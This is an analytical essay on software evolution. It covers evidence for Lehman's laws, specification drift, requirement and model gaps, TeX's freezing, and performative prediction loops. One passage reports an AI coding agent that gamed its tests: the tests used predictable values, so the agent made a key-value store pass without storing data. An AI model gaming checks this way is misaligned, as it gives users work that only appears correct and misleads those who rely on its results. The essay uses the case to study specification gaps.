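Neamtiu and colleagues measured complexity in five ways, and the result depended on which measure they used. One was cyclomatic complexity, the number of branch points in a piece of code plus one, so a function with two "if" statements scores 3. Another was coupling, the extent to which modules depend on shared data. The totals for both rose in all nine programs, as one would expect of growing programs. When the researchers divided the totals by the number of possible pairs of modules, cyclomatic complexity rose in three programs and coupling in one.

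That division can make a growing program look less entangled than it is. Suppose each module shares data with three others. Ten modules then have 15 links among 45 possible pairs, a ratio of 0.33. Twenty modules have 30 links among 190 pairs, and the ratio drops to 0.16, although each module is as entangled as before.

Averages are also hard to interpret for Linux. Israeli and Feitelson found that the median cyclomatic complexity of a function fell from 4 in 1994 to 2 after early 2003, partly because developers added so many small functions. Over the same years, the number of functions scoring 50 or more rose from 15 to about 400. The difficulty of a developer's work depends on the complexity of the functions that need changing. Neamtiu and colleagues found that most changes fell on a small fraction of the code, so a falling average over all functions may be a poor measure of that difficulty.

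The most recent of these tests, *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (Torres, Baltes and colleagues, 2025), measured the entropy of the code in 95 actively maintained Java projects. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the code that each distinct word makes up. Two equally common words give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. Total information content rose over the history of 94 of the projects, which the researchers count as agreement with the second law. But a growing program usually acquires new names, and these can raise the total even if the code is no harder to change. Information per file, a better guide, rose in about 21% of the projects. Nearly all the others eventually got it under control, though usually not until 30 to 50% of the way through their history.

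Israeli and Feitelson conclude that the second law is very hard to prove or disprove because it exempts any program whose developers worked to reduce complexity. They found such work in Linux, where developers replaced one function's long list of cases with a table and cut its cyclomatic complexity from almost 600 to 6. Herraiz and colleagues list Linux as evidence against the second and seventh laws, but Israeli and Feitelson thought that maintenance had prevented the decline, as both laws allow. A proper test would have to record how much effort developers put into tidying the code, and whether changes took longer where they neglected it.

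The seventh law, declining quality, also makes an exception for systems whose developers work to prevent the decline, and it is harder to measure. None of the nine C programs showed a rise in known faults, either in total or relative to size. In a 2008 review of studies of open-source software, Fernández-Ramil and colleagues concluded instead that the number of faults tends to grow, and they judged the law possibly confirmed. Israeli and Feitelson measured Linux with an index that gives higher scores to short, simple, well-documented functions, and found that its score improved over time.

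All three approaches miss much of what Lehman meant by quality. Neamtiu and colleagues point out that a program with more users will attract more fault reports even if it is getting no worse, and that interviewing users would be an alternative. An index of tidy code would not reflect the till's outdated tax rate. And because developers were adapting all these programs, the results don't show the effects of the neglect that the law warns of.

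The table lists the results by law. A dash means that the researchers did not test the law or that the law did not yet exist. The results for 1982, for Linux to 2000 and for Vasa's systems come from the review by Herraiz and colleagues. Neamtiu and colleagues instead describe Lawrence's result as not supporting the second law.

| Law | FEAST | Lawrence's systems, 1982 | Linux to 2000 | Linux to 2008 | Nine C programs | Vasa's 40 systems | glibc | 95 Java projects |
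|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Continuing change | consistent | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| II. Increasing complexity | consistent | disputed | no | undecided | depends on measure | no | until about 1998, then undecided | yes |
| III. Self-regulation | consistent | no | no | indirect support | mostly | yes | – | no |
| IV. Constant work rate | under study | no | no | probable | no | no | roughly | no |
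| V. Familiarity | consistent | no | no | partly | no | yes | unclear | left open |
| VI. Continuing growth | consistent | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | until 2005 | – |
| VII. Declining quality | neither | – | – | undecided | no | no | – | – |
| VIII. Feedback system | consistent | – | – | anecdotal | depends on measure | – | – | – |

### Could any measurement refute the first law?

The row for continuing change is the only one without a failure, partly because of how researchers tested the law. Neamtiu and colleagues asked whether the average number of changes in a release was greater than zero. Developers issue a release because they have changed something, so the answer was almost certain to be yes. Torres and colleagues counted the law as confirmed because no project's entropy stayed constant, but nearly every edit to the code changes its entropy.

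Since Lehman reworded the law in 1978, only a program that nobody adapts and that still satisfies its users as well as before could contradict it. But Neamtiu and colleagues chose only programs under active maintenance, and so did Torres and colleagues. This is survivorship bias, like testing whether people lose fitness when they stop exercising by examining only people who still exercise.

The definition of type E can also exclude counterexamples. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues had to decide whether glibc was E-type, because it mainly implements published standards and could arguably be P-type. They settled on E, partly because the standards and the machines it supported had changed so much. Herraiz and colleagues write that Koch's abandoned projects should not count because "nonevolving projects cannot be considered E-type software". Excluding them is sensible in a study of growth, but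 the same rule would exclude the very programs that might refute the first law.

To test the law of continuing change fairly, a researcher would have to decide which programs are E-type by what people use them for, before looking at how much anyone changed them. Suppose a company that sold accounting software to small firms went bankrupt ten years ago, and 200 firms kept using the last version. The researcher could compare them with similar firms whose supplier stayed in business, using yearly surveys of how many jobs the staff did by hand because the software couldn't do them, what its errors cost, and how satisfied the firms were. The bankruptcy is useful because it stopped the changes whether or not the customers needed any, whereas developers who choose to stop may do so because nothing in the environment is changing.

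If the 200 firms grew steadily less satisfied than the others, the law would have its first direct support. If most were as content as before, the law would be wrong about software of that kind. The researcher would also have to find the firms that gave up the program, since it probably still suited those that kept it. Continued use is not a reliable measure of satisfaction, because a firm may keep software it dislikes to avoid the cost of moving its records. Israeli and Feitelson noticed that many people kept using old versions of Linux long after newer ones came out. That suggests that some users would rather avoid change, but maintainers were still issuing fixes for several of those versions, and nobody asked the users how satisfied they were.

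Even a good study would be hard to interpret, because Lehman attached no rate to the word "progressively". If the 200 firms were still happy after ten years, a defender could reply that the trouble would start in the eleventh. The best part of Jones's case against the laws is that they are too vague to prove wrong or to use for predictions. A more specific claim, such as that at least half of such firms will need a new manual workaround within three years, could be proved wrong and would be useful to a buyer.

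The history of glibc comes closest to the missing evidence. The library stopped growing around 2005 and stayed between 1.06 and 1.11 million lines until the end of the study, while almost all Linux distributions kept using it. This appears to contradict the sixth law, continuing growth. The researchers suggest, though, that the library had entered a late stage in which developers mostly fix problems, and that it would eventually satisfy fewer people. The lack of growth doesn't contradict the first law, because the developers were still correcting errors and adapting the code to new machines.

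An earlier episode bears more directly on the first law. In 1992 the developers of Linux were unhappy with how glibc was developing, so they made their own version and maintained it separately until 1996. During those years glibc was changing and growing, but not in the ways they needed. This is some evidence that users become dissatisfied when a program fails to adapt to them. It also shows why the number of changes is a poor measure of adaptation, since glibc would have looked healthy by that count.

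### Does changing the code mean changing the specification?

Nearly all these studies measured code, and code can change while the specification stays the same, as when a programmer corrects a typing error or splits a long function in two to make it easier to read. *The Divine Software Engineering Comedy* (2025), a satirical essay on research in the field, criticizes such papers for leaving out the context and the reasons people changed the code.

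Neamtiu and colleagues separated changes to a function's body, the code that carries out its task, from changes to its signature, the list of inputs and outputs that other code relies on. Bodies changed between 15.5 and 30.3 times as often as signatures, so most edits left the connections between pieces of code as they were. This is only a clue to how often the specification changed, because an edit to a function's body alone can put a new requirement into effect, as raising the till's tax rate does.

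Linux provides better evidence that changes outside a program drive changes inside it. Developers write a driver for a sound card only after someone has built the card, so the large share of the kernel that deals with particular hardware reflects changes in its environment. Israeli and Feitelson admit that a new driver is a new feature as well as an adaptation, which makes it hard to say whether it supports the first law or the sixth. They also found that the number of system calls, the requests that other programs can make of the kernel, increased. Linux has had to do more as its code has grown, but its basic purpose is still to let programs run on a computer's hardware.

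The written specifications for glibc are on record. In 1992 the library covered the 1989 C standard and the 1990 POSIX standard for Unix-like systems. It later covered parts of the 1999 C standard and more of POSIX. The documents that define a correct glibc have changed several times, but its purpose is still to give C programs a standard set of functions.

Sorting changes by cause would bring researchers closer to measuring drift. Kemerer and Slaughter did this for more than 25,000 changes to financial software over more than twenty years, separating corrections of faults from adaptations and improvements. But even an adaptation may only restore what the owners wanted all along, as when the warehouse raises its reorder level because deliveries have slowed. To find out whether the purpose had changed, a researcher would have to ask the owners what they wanted when they bought the software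 and what they want now, then compare their answers with dated copies of the specification.

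## Is specification drift inevitable?

No study has measured how satisfied people remain with an E-type program that nobody changes, so the case for the first law rests mainly on an argument about assumptions. That argument establishes that nobody can guarantee that a real-world specification will stay up to date. But whether a particular specification will go out of date while people still use it depends on how often the assumptions behind it become false.

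### Lehman's argument from assumptions

Lehman and Ramil set the argument out in roughly these steps:

1. The environment of an E-type program has an unlimited number of properties.
2. A program is finite, so its builders can represent only some of them.
3. Leaving a property out amounts to assuming that it doesn't matter. There is no limit to what the builders leave out, so there is no limit to the program's assumptions.
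4. The world changes, and so do users' needs and expectations. Some assumptions that were true when people began using the program become false.
5. A false assumption can make the program's results unsatisfactory, and then somebody has to change the program.

The third step uses "assumption" broadly. The shop's till has no code about the colour of the carpet, so its builders count as having assumed that the carpet would not affect the sales tax. Nearly all of the unlimited assumptions are like this, and nobody will ever have reason to think about them. The fourth and fifth steps are also weaker than the conclusion. Lehman and Ramil write that a growing number of assumptions "may become invalid" and that this is likely to make the program less satisfactory, but they conclude that maintenance never ends.

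In the late 1980s Lehman further concluded that nobody can be certain what an E-type program will do in the real world, or know exactly where the uncertainty lies. This is the principle of software uncertainty. Neither a record free of failures nor a proof that the program meets its specification removes the uncertainty. Lehman and Ramil anticipate the objection that this is trivial because hardware can always fail, and reply that they mean something else. They consider false assumptions a far more likely cause of failure than any other source of uncertainty, but concede that the likelihood of an unsatisfactory result "may be small".

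One of their examples is the two-digit year. Programmers used to save space by storing 1965 as 65, which worked as long as every date a program handled was in the 1900s. A pension program that subtracts the year of birth from the current year gives someone born in 1965 an age of 34 in 1999 and −65 in 2000. The assumption that every date was in the 1900s became false at a time anyone could have predicted.

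Another of their examples is the control software for the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), which did not account for the moon's gravity. LEP was a particle accelerator in a circular tunnel 27 km long at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Moon Tug on Giant Accelerator Detected*, odd results led physicists to check the energy of the beams, which they found varied with the time of day and the phase of the moon. The moon's gravity deforms the ground around the tunnel and changes its circumference by about 1.5 mm. This made the calculated energy wrong by about 10 million electronvolts, or about 0.02%, which mattered because the experiments needed very precise figures.

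Lehman and Ramil present both cases as errors that arise when the world changes. But the moon was already pulling on the ground under Geneva before anyone dug the tunnel, so the physicists' description of the environment was wrong from the start, which is not drift.

### What a specification needs from the world

Zave and Michael Jackson, who studied how engineers work out what a system should achieve, found a more exact way to locate a false assumption. Their framework, which they published in 1997, separates three kinds of statement. R is the requirement, S is the specification of the machine, and W is a description of how the environment behaves, whatever the machine does. The specification is adequate if

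W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from W and S together.

Take a car park with 300 spaces, whose owner wants every driver who gets in to find a space (R). One sensor in the road counts vehicles in and another counts them out. The specification (S) is to start from zero when the car park is empty, and to keep the entrance barrier down whenever the number in minus the number out is 300. Nothing about parking follows from S alone. The engineers also need some facts about the environment (W):

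- There are 300 spaces, and each vehicle takes up one of them.
- Every vehicle trips a sensor once on its way in and once on its way out.
- No vehicle gets in while the barrier is down.

Given these facts, the count always equals the number of vehicles inside. It can never go above 300, so there is a space for every driver.

Now suppose the owner removes 20 spaces to make room for a bicycle shed. W has changed, but the barrier still lets in 300 vehicles for 280 spaces. Or suppose all the spaces remain, but a clinic opens next door and the owner reserves ten of them for its doctors. W is still true and the old R still follows from it, but R is no longer what the owner wants. Or suppose nothing has changed since opening day, but motorcyclists have always ridden round the end of the barrier, where the sensor misses them. Each motorcycle takes up a space that the count doesn't include, so W was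 false from the start.

In all three cases somebody ends up driving in circles. The bicycle shed and the clinic are examples of drift, but the motorcycles are a mistake from the start, however long the owner takes to notice it. As in the warehouse, verification would find nothing wrong, and the derivation of the old R from W and S is still valid.

Zave writes that the framework lets engineers determine exactly when they have finished their requirements work. But the derivation assumes that W is true, and the work is finished only if it is. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, using definitions from the 1997 paper, also limits the environment to the part of the world relevant to the project. Somebody has to decide what is relevant and may leave something out, as the car park's engineers left out motorcycles.

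### The requirement gap and the model gap

Gaps in a specification matter more when AI agents write the code, because agents can quickly try many programs until one passes the tests. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under names and returns it on request. The agent produced a version that was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but didn't store the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program could recalculate each one when a test requested it.

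Two separate faults made this possible. First, nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever its users put into it. This is a *requirement gap*, a difference between the stated requirements and what the responsible people want. Second, the test data were predictable, while real data can be anything. This is a *model gap*, a difference between the environment assumed during checking and the real one. Random test data would have prevented the trick, but the requirements would still have omitted storage.

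Tests can also miss an error because they cover only some of the possible cases. A sound formal proof can in principle avoid this problem because it covers every case the assumed environment allows, but it does not close the requirement gap or the model gap.

Either gap may exist from the first day or open later. Only a gap that opens or widens later is drift. The table sorts the car park's problems this way and includes one more example.

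| | Requirement gap | Model gap |
|---|---|---|
| From the first day (original mistake) | Nobody wrote down that wheelchair users need wider spaces | Motorcycles get in without tripping the sensor |
| Opened later (drift) | The owner decides to keep ten spaces free for the clinic | The owner removes 20 spaces |

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that the written requirements allow exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept in every relevant situation. But people know things they never think to put into words, such as that a store should store things. They also discover what they want by watching a system work. A company may not realise that a person should approve large refunds until an agent has paid out its first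 four-figure one. Nobody could show these people every situation in advance, either. An engineer could train a program to predict their judgements, but it might match all their past judgements and still get the next one wrong.

Certifying that the model gap is closed would require showing that the model leaves out nothing that matters, and studying the model can't show what is missing from it. Trying the system in the real world helps, but some conditions, such as a large power cut, are too expensive or dangerous to create, and others don't exist yet. Using the system may also change how people behave. A formal description of the whole environment would be another model that someone would have to check against the world.

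LEP's physicists, for example, had left out other influences as well as the moon's effect. CERN Courier reports that rain and meltwater filling Lac Léman weighed down one side of the ring and distorted it with the seasons. In 1993 the physicists noticed random variations in the energy during the day, which turned out to come from the electric trains to Paris. Physicists designing a larger collider have since allowed for the tides. In *Polarization and Centre-of-mass Energy Calibration at FCC-ee* (2019), they predict an energy swing of around 120 million electronvolts and plan to adjust the machine's radio frequency as the ring stretches and shrinks. Their model is better than LEP's, but they can't use it to prove that they have found every influence on the energy.

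Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for cases in which both the wants and the world have explicit bounds. An 8-bit adder, for example, is a circuit that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 256, so 200 and 100 give 44. If this is all anyone wants from the circuit, an engineer can state it exactly in the requirement and include all 65,536 pairs of inputs and the fixed rules of logic in the model. The engineer can then certify that both gaps are closed. If someone also cares how fast the adder is or whether it works in a hot car, the engineer must extend the requirement and the model, and either may have a gap.

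The adder is in effect an S-type program. Checking a proof in a formal system is similar, although a requirement gap remains if someone formalized the original conjecture incorrectly.

### From "no guarantee" to "will fail"

The conclusion that every program in an open world will eventually let its users down requires a premise about how often the assumptions that matter become false. It is not enough that nobody can rule out a false assumption, because the same is true of a kitchen chair. Its maker assumed something about how heavy people are and how they sit, and the world of chairs is also open and changing, yet many chairs outlast their owners.

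Suppose, for example, that a program depends on 200 assumptions, and each has a 0.5% chance of becoming false in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails within a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over three years, it is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%. For a program with only five such assumptions, the chance of a failure within a year is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%, and it takes nearly 28 years to reach 50%. Nobody can certify that either program is free of false assumptions, but the owner of the larger one should expect about one assumption to fail each year. The owner of the smaller one may well retire it before any of its assumptions fail.

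Lehman's claim that the assumptions are unlimited in number doesn't establish the stronger conclusion. If infinitely many assumptions each had the same chance of failing, failure would be certain, but then no program would work for even a day. Suppose instead that the shakiest assumption has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the next 0.5%, the next 0.25%, and so on, with each chance half the one before. These infinitely many chances add up to 2%, so the chance of any failure in a year is just under 2%.

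The total of the chances is therefore a better guide than the number of assumptions, which is arbitrary. "Every vehicle trips a sensor" can count as one assumption or as dozens, such as that the power stays on and that no snow plough tears up the road. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called the difficulty of listing all these conditions the qualification problem, and Krentsel and colleagues cite it as an early form of their own argument.

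The 63% figure also depends on the 200 assumptions failing independently. Assumptions can fail together, as they did on 1 January 2000, when a single event made the same assumption false in a huge number of programs. If all 200 depended on one event with a 0.5% chance of happening each year, the yearly chance of any failure would be 0.5% instead of 63%, but all 200 would fail at once.

Some failures do no harm. If the car park never holds more than 200 vehicles, the owner can remove 20 spaces without inconveniencing anybody. Krentsel and colleagues likewise point out that a program may pass its checks despite a gap and never misbehave, because the condition that would expose the gap never occurs. A realistic estimate would count only the failures that users would mind, and add the chance that what users want will change.

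If the yearly chance of failure stays above some fixed level, however low, failure becomes practically certain given enough time. Drift is inevitable in that sense, but "enough time" could be centuries, and few programs run for more than a few decades. To estimate how long a program is likely to last, its owner needs to estimate that yearly chance. Lehman and Ramil recommended in 2001 that developers estimate and record how likely each part of the environment is to change. Such records, kept for many programs and compared with what happened later, would supply the missing evidence about whether the yearly chance of failure stays above a fixed level and how high that level is.

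### Programs that people have stopped changing

The best-known program whose author deliberately stopped developing it is TeX, Donald Knuth's system for typesetting books and papers, especially mathematical ones. Knuth had kept TeX stable for more than five years when he agreed to one last set of changes, which included accepting 256 different characters in text instead of 128. *The New Versions of TeX and METAFONT* (Knuth, 1989) explains that he had wrongly expected text to go on using at most 128, because he doubted that a keyboard with 256 would be efficient. A set of 128 is enough for English but leaves little room for the accented letters of other languages.

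A year later, Knuth (1990), in *The future of TEX and METAFONT*, announced that he had stopped developing TeX and would correct only extremely serious bugs. He accepted that anyone can improve a complex system, but held that "an unchanging system has great value". Each round of corrections adds a digit to the version number, which approaches π. According to the TeX FAQ's *What is the future of TeX?*, Knuth wants the number to become π when he dies, after which nobody may change his source code.

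TeX has stayed frozen. Knuth reported in *Recent News* that the 2021 corrections broke nothing that used to work and that upgrading was optional. In March 2026 the TeX Users Group was still holding the error reports received since then for his next round of corrections. One of them is about a sentence in the manual that gives the wrong paragraph for where TeX will detect a missing bracket.

TeX does a job in the real world, and people still use it after more than 35 years with hardly any changes. This is good evidence against the idea that every such program needs frequent revision. TeX may have lasted partly because it depends on so little, since it reads text and works out where each character goes on the page. Knuth also spent thousands of hours making sure that TeX produces essentially the same results on all computers, a requirement that favours stability. Somebody who wants a paper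 from 1990 to come out the same today benefits from the lack of change.

Other users' needs did change, and other programmers wrote successors to meet them. By 2018, according to the TeX FAQ, most users ran pdfTeX, and two other successors, XeTeX and LuaTeX, fully supported Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all writing systems. Someone who has to put Arabic and Chinese in the same document would find the 1990 program unsatisfactory, as the first law predicts. Freezing TeX did such users little harm because other people were free to build on it. A firm that froze its own accounting software could not count on volunteers to write a successor.

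A short life also protects a program. If a club secretary writes a script to convert an address list and runs it only once, it doesn't matter which of its assumptions become false afterward. Even the program with 200 assumptions has only an 11% chance of failing within six weeks, and a conference may need its registration page for no longer than that. The danger is that people keep such programs longer than they planned. A programmer who stored years as two digits in 1970 was in effect assuming that somebody would replace the program before 2000, but many such programs were still in use as that year approached.

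### How much of the change is necessary?

Kelley (2024), in *Why We Can't Have Nice Software*, objects that finished software keeps working without maintenance, because bits don't rot. Kelley grants that real progress sometimes creates work, as when better hardware comes out or an improvement to a component breaks the programs that rely on it. Once somebody adapts the software, it is finished again. But Kelley blames much of the remaining work on companies that must make more profit every year and therefore keep altering products that were already good. For example, a Windows update that put advertisements in the start menu and changed the look of the control panel made work for Microsoft's programmers and for anyone whose software used the standard Windows interface.

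The blog post *Laws of Software Evolution*, on the site Entropic Thoughts, replies to Kelley, whose explanation it describes as "manufactured demand". The post agrees that programmers can finish some software by meeting a detailed specification, but says that most of the software its author encounters has to keep up with people, who change their attitudes and ways of working. It adds that Lehman formulated his first laws in 1974, before companies adopted the practices Kelley complains about.

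The date suggests that the need for maintenance is older than advertisements in the start menu, but it doesn't show how much of today's maintenance is necessary, and Lehman's first data came from IBM, which also sought profit. Kelley's objection is another reason not to use the number of changes to a program as a measure of how much its users needed them.

Kelley's explanation weakens the argument from assumptions much less. Suppose a two-person company sells a stock-control program that uses the standard Windows interface. If Microsoft changes the interface, the program may stop working properly, and the owners must repair it whether Microsoft acted out of greed or for good technical reasons. Kelley explains why part of the environment keeps changing, but people whose programs depend on that part must still update them.

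The explanation implies that the rate of change is partly a matter of choice. Kelley argues that companies would waste less work if they kept to a common standard for some years and then moved to a newer one together. In the invented example, this would lower the yearly chance that an assumption fails. A messaging program that relied on one stable standard would need fewer repairs than one that had to work with six rival systems, although its users could still change their minds about what they wanted.

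## What happens when a program changes the world it was specified for?

Microsoft would have changed its interface even if the two-person company had never sold its stock-control program. Other changes in a program's environment happen only because people use the program. Each revision could then create the need for the next, which looks like the best argument for endless revision, though mathematical work on forecasts that influence what they forecast supports it only in part. Some of these loops settle by themselves, while others swing back and forth or keep growing.

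### Outside change and self-caused change

Machine-learning researchers call a change exogenous if it would have happened without the program, and endogenous if using the program caused it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on endogenous change, gives examples of both from health care. An ageing population changes a hospital's patients regardless of its software. A program that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital can change how many do, because staff may step in to help those at high risk.

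Suppose a hospital's records show that 40% of heart patients who live alone return within a month of going home. The specification requires the program to estimate each patient's risk from past records and list everyone above 30%. Nurses start phoning the patients on the list every other day and catch problems early, so only 15% of the heart patients who live alone now return. The program still estimates their risk at 40%, which is now too high. A programmer refits it to the latest records, and the new release estimates their risk at 15% and leaves them off the list. The nurses stop phoning them, the share who return climbs back to 40%, and the programmer has to revise the program again.

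The local population may be ageing at the same time, which would push readmissions up, and the records show only the combined result. The hospital could separate the two causes by giving the list to half its wards, chosen at random. Ageing would affect both halves, so a lasting difference between them would be due to the program.

An owner can catch up with outside change, at least for a while. If ageing has raised everyone's risk by a tenth, refitting the program corrects its estimates without affecting how people age. When the program itself causes the change, refitting it may alter what the programmer has just measured. Lehman's feedback law covers such loops but offers no way to tell whether one will settle.

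### A forecast that influences what it forecasts

Economists worried about this problem before software existed. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome always lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the forecast without sudden jumps, a graph of the outcome against the forecast is an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right. The line must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. A forecast published at that value comes true.

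Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt brought the idea into machine learning in 2020 as *performative prediction*, in which using a predictor changes the data it is meant to predict. Their framework describes a predictor by its adjustable numbers, or parameters, θ. When people use predictor θ, the data they generate follow a distribution D(θ). Ordinary machine learning assumes this distribution is the same for every θ. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the predictor does on a data point z, and Risk(θ, D) is its average loss on data from D.

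A predictor θ_S is *stable* if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)). It is the best predictor for the data that its own use produces, so a programmer who refits it to those data gets the same predictor. A predictor θ_O is *optimal* if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), meaning that it has the lowest risk when each predictor is judged on the data that its own use produces. A stable predictor need not be optimal, because using a different predictor might make the data easier to predict.

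The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the predictor can influence the data. The distribution is ε-sensitive if the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is never more than ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance the data points would have to move to turn one into the other.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining, in which a programmer releases a predictor, collects new data, refits and releases again, converges to a single stable point if

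ε < γ/β

The loss function is γ-strongly convex if its slope rises at a rate of at least γ as the parameters move in any direction, so a high γ means the loss climbs steeply on either side of the best predictor. It is β-smooth in the data if moving a data point by one unit changes that slope by at most β. Under these conditions, a difference of one unit between two predictors becomes a difference of at most εβ/γ after refitting. If εβ/γ is below 1, differences shrink every round, and after k rounds the distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the initial distance.

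Take a yearly festival whose organisers publish a forecast of attendance. Ten thousand people come whatever the forecast, and others come because they expect a crowd, so that in thousands

attendance = 10 + ε × forecast

The organisers want to minimise the squared error, (forecast − attendance)². The slope of this loss, 2 × (forecast − attendance), rises by 2 for each unit added to the forecast and falls by 2 for each unit added to attendance. So γ and β are both 2, and the condition is ε < 1. Each year the best refit is to forecast last year's attendance.

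With ε = 0.5 and a first forecast of 0, the forecasts run 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and approach 20. The distance to 20 halves every year, as the theorem implies. With ε = 1.2, they run 0, 10, 22, 36.4 and keep climbing, by more each time, until the showground is full. If it holds 60,000, the forecast reaches 60 after two more years and stays there. A loop that diverges on paper may, in practice, run until it hits a physical limit.

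The first case undermines the simplest argument that a program must be revised endlessly if it changes the world it was specified for. The forecast changes the crowd every year, yet once the organisers publish a forecast of 20,000, that many people come, and nobody has to revise anything until something else changes. In both cases, only the predictor changes. The organisers still want a low forecast error in the tenth year, as they did in the first, much as the rules of chess stay fixed while programmers rewrite a chess program's search.

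Organisers who understand the loop don't have to wait for it to settle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how to calculate the strength of the feedback, ε, from three forecasts in a row. The forecasts 0, 10 and 15 rise by 10 and then by 5, so ε is 5/10 = 0.5. The organisers can then go straight to the stable forecast, which is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20.

But this works only if nothing else is changing. Suppose a new railway station brings 3,000 extra people from the second year on. The forecasts then run 0, 10, 18, so the ratio of the increases is 0.8, and the same calculation gives a stable forecast of 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. The right answer is 13/(1 − 0.5) = 26, but the organisers get 50 because they count the extra people from the station as an effect of their own forecast.

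If outside change continues, the stable point keeps moving. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data in round t as a mixture, (1 − α_t)·D(θ) + α_t·P_t, where D(θ) responds to the predictor and P_t changes for outside reasons. They prove that under a similar condition on ε, the total extra loss from retraining is limited by how far the stable point travels. Suppose the festival's forecast has settled at 20,000, and then the number who come regardless grows by 1,000 a year. The forecast falls short by 1,000 in the first year, 1,500 in the second and 1,750 in the third, and the shortfall approaches 2,000. Without feedback it would stay at 1,000. The feedback still doesn't make the shortfall grow without limit, but it makes the organisers slower to catch up with outside change.

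Lee and Zrnic also find that data the predictor can't influence make retraining more stable. If at least half of the data in every round are of this kind, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity.

### How strongly do deployed systems change behaviour?

The convergence theorem covers only systems with weak influence, and some deployed systems have a strong influence. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much the order of search results affects what people click. Their Chrome extension randomly either left each Google or Bing results page alone or rearranged it, for example by swapping the first two results. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for people to notice. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 people ran the extension, which recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 were usable. Nearly all of the clicks were on Google.

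Google's first ordinary result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, well over half its clicks. On the few pages that had shopping boxes, moving the result down one place, combined with the boxes and advertisements above it, cut its clicks by 66%.

The researchers had contacted the participants personally or by email, so the participants may not be typical of search users. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect from moving a result down two places in Britain, as part of an antitrust case against Google. An older observational study of search advertising also found an effect of position. *Performative Power* (2022) reports that study's estimate that showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second gained 0.0048 clicks per showing. This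 is about one extra click in 200 showings, or 21% more than the second slot's average.

These percentages aren't values of ε, which depends on how one measures distance between predictors. They also measure only how people respond to a ranking they have just seen. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assumed that rearranging one page of results did not affect what people did in later searches, and they kept the changes small partly for that reason. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how people's habits change over months of use, which matters more for specification drift.

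The experiment did show how a feedback loop can settle on the wrong ranking. Under every order the researchers tried, whichever result came first got the most clicks. An engineer who ranked pages by clicks would therefore find that the data supported almost any order already in use, and the researchers describe all these rankings as close to stable. Relevance still mattered, since Google's first choice drew more clicks when placed first than other results did there, but the engineer could discover this only by trying another order.

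Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable predictor produces never provide evidence against it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) likewise warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable predictor can be far from optimal. So the owner of a program that no longer needs retraining can't conclude that it serves its users well.

### Loops that do not settle

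The theorem's condition also rules out sudden jumps, which are common because people use cutoffs to act on predictions. In the hospital, a patient with a predicted risk of 31% gets phone calls and one with 29% gets none. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example from education. Schools often offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and data from public schools in Wisconsin show a jump in the likelihood of graduation at that cutoff. In a later paper, the same researchers call the usual restrictions on a predictor's influence "patently false in practice".

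They use a simple case to show what can go wrong, and it fits the hospital well. Suppose all the patients in a group are alike. If their predicted risk is above 0.5, nurses phone them and none return. Otherwise, nobody phones and all return. If the program first predicts 0, every patient returns, so the refit predicts 1. The nurses then phone everyone, nobody returns, and the next refit predicts 0 again. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no single prediction is stable.

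Farina and Perdomo solve this problem by choosing at random between several predictors. Suppose the hospital tosses a coin each week to decide whether to predict 0.50 or 0.51. If all the patients return in half the weeks and none return in the other half, the average squared error is about 0.255. The best single prediction for those data is 0.50, with an error of 0.25, so refitting would barely reduce the error. They prove that a nearly stable mixture exists however the data change in response to the predictions, and that common learning methods find one. However, the hospital would have to accept that whether a patient gets phone calls depends on a coin toss.

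It may also need many releases to find the mixture. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their earlier method could need a hundred times as many releases for ten times the precision. The new one needs only a fixed number of extra releases for each tenfold gain, but that number grows with the number of parameters. The new method is practical if a few dozen parameters determine the predictions. For a model with a million, the guarantee could require millions of releases, although a particular loop might settle much sooner.

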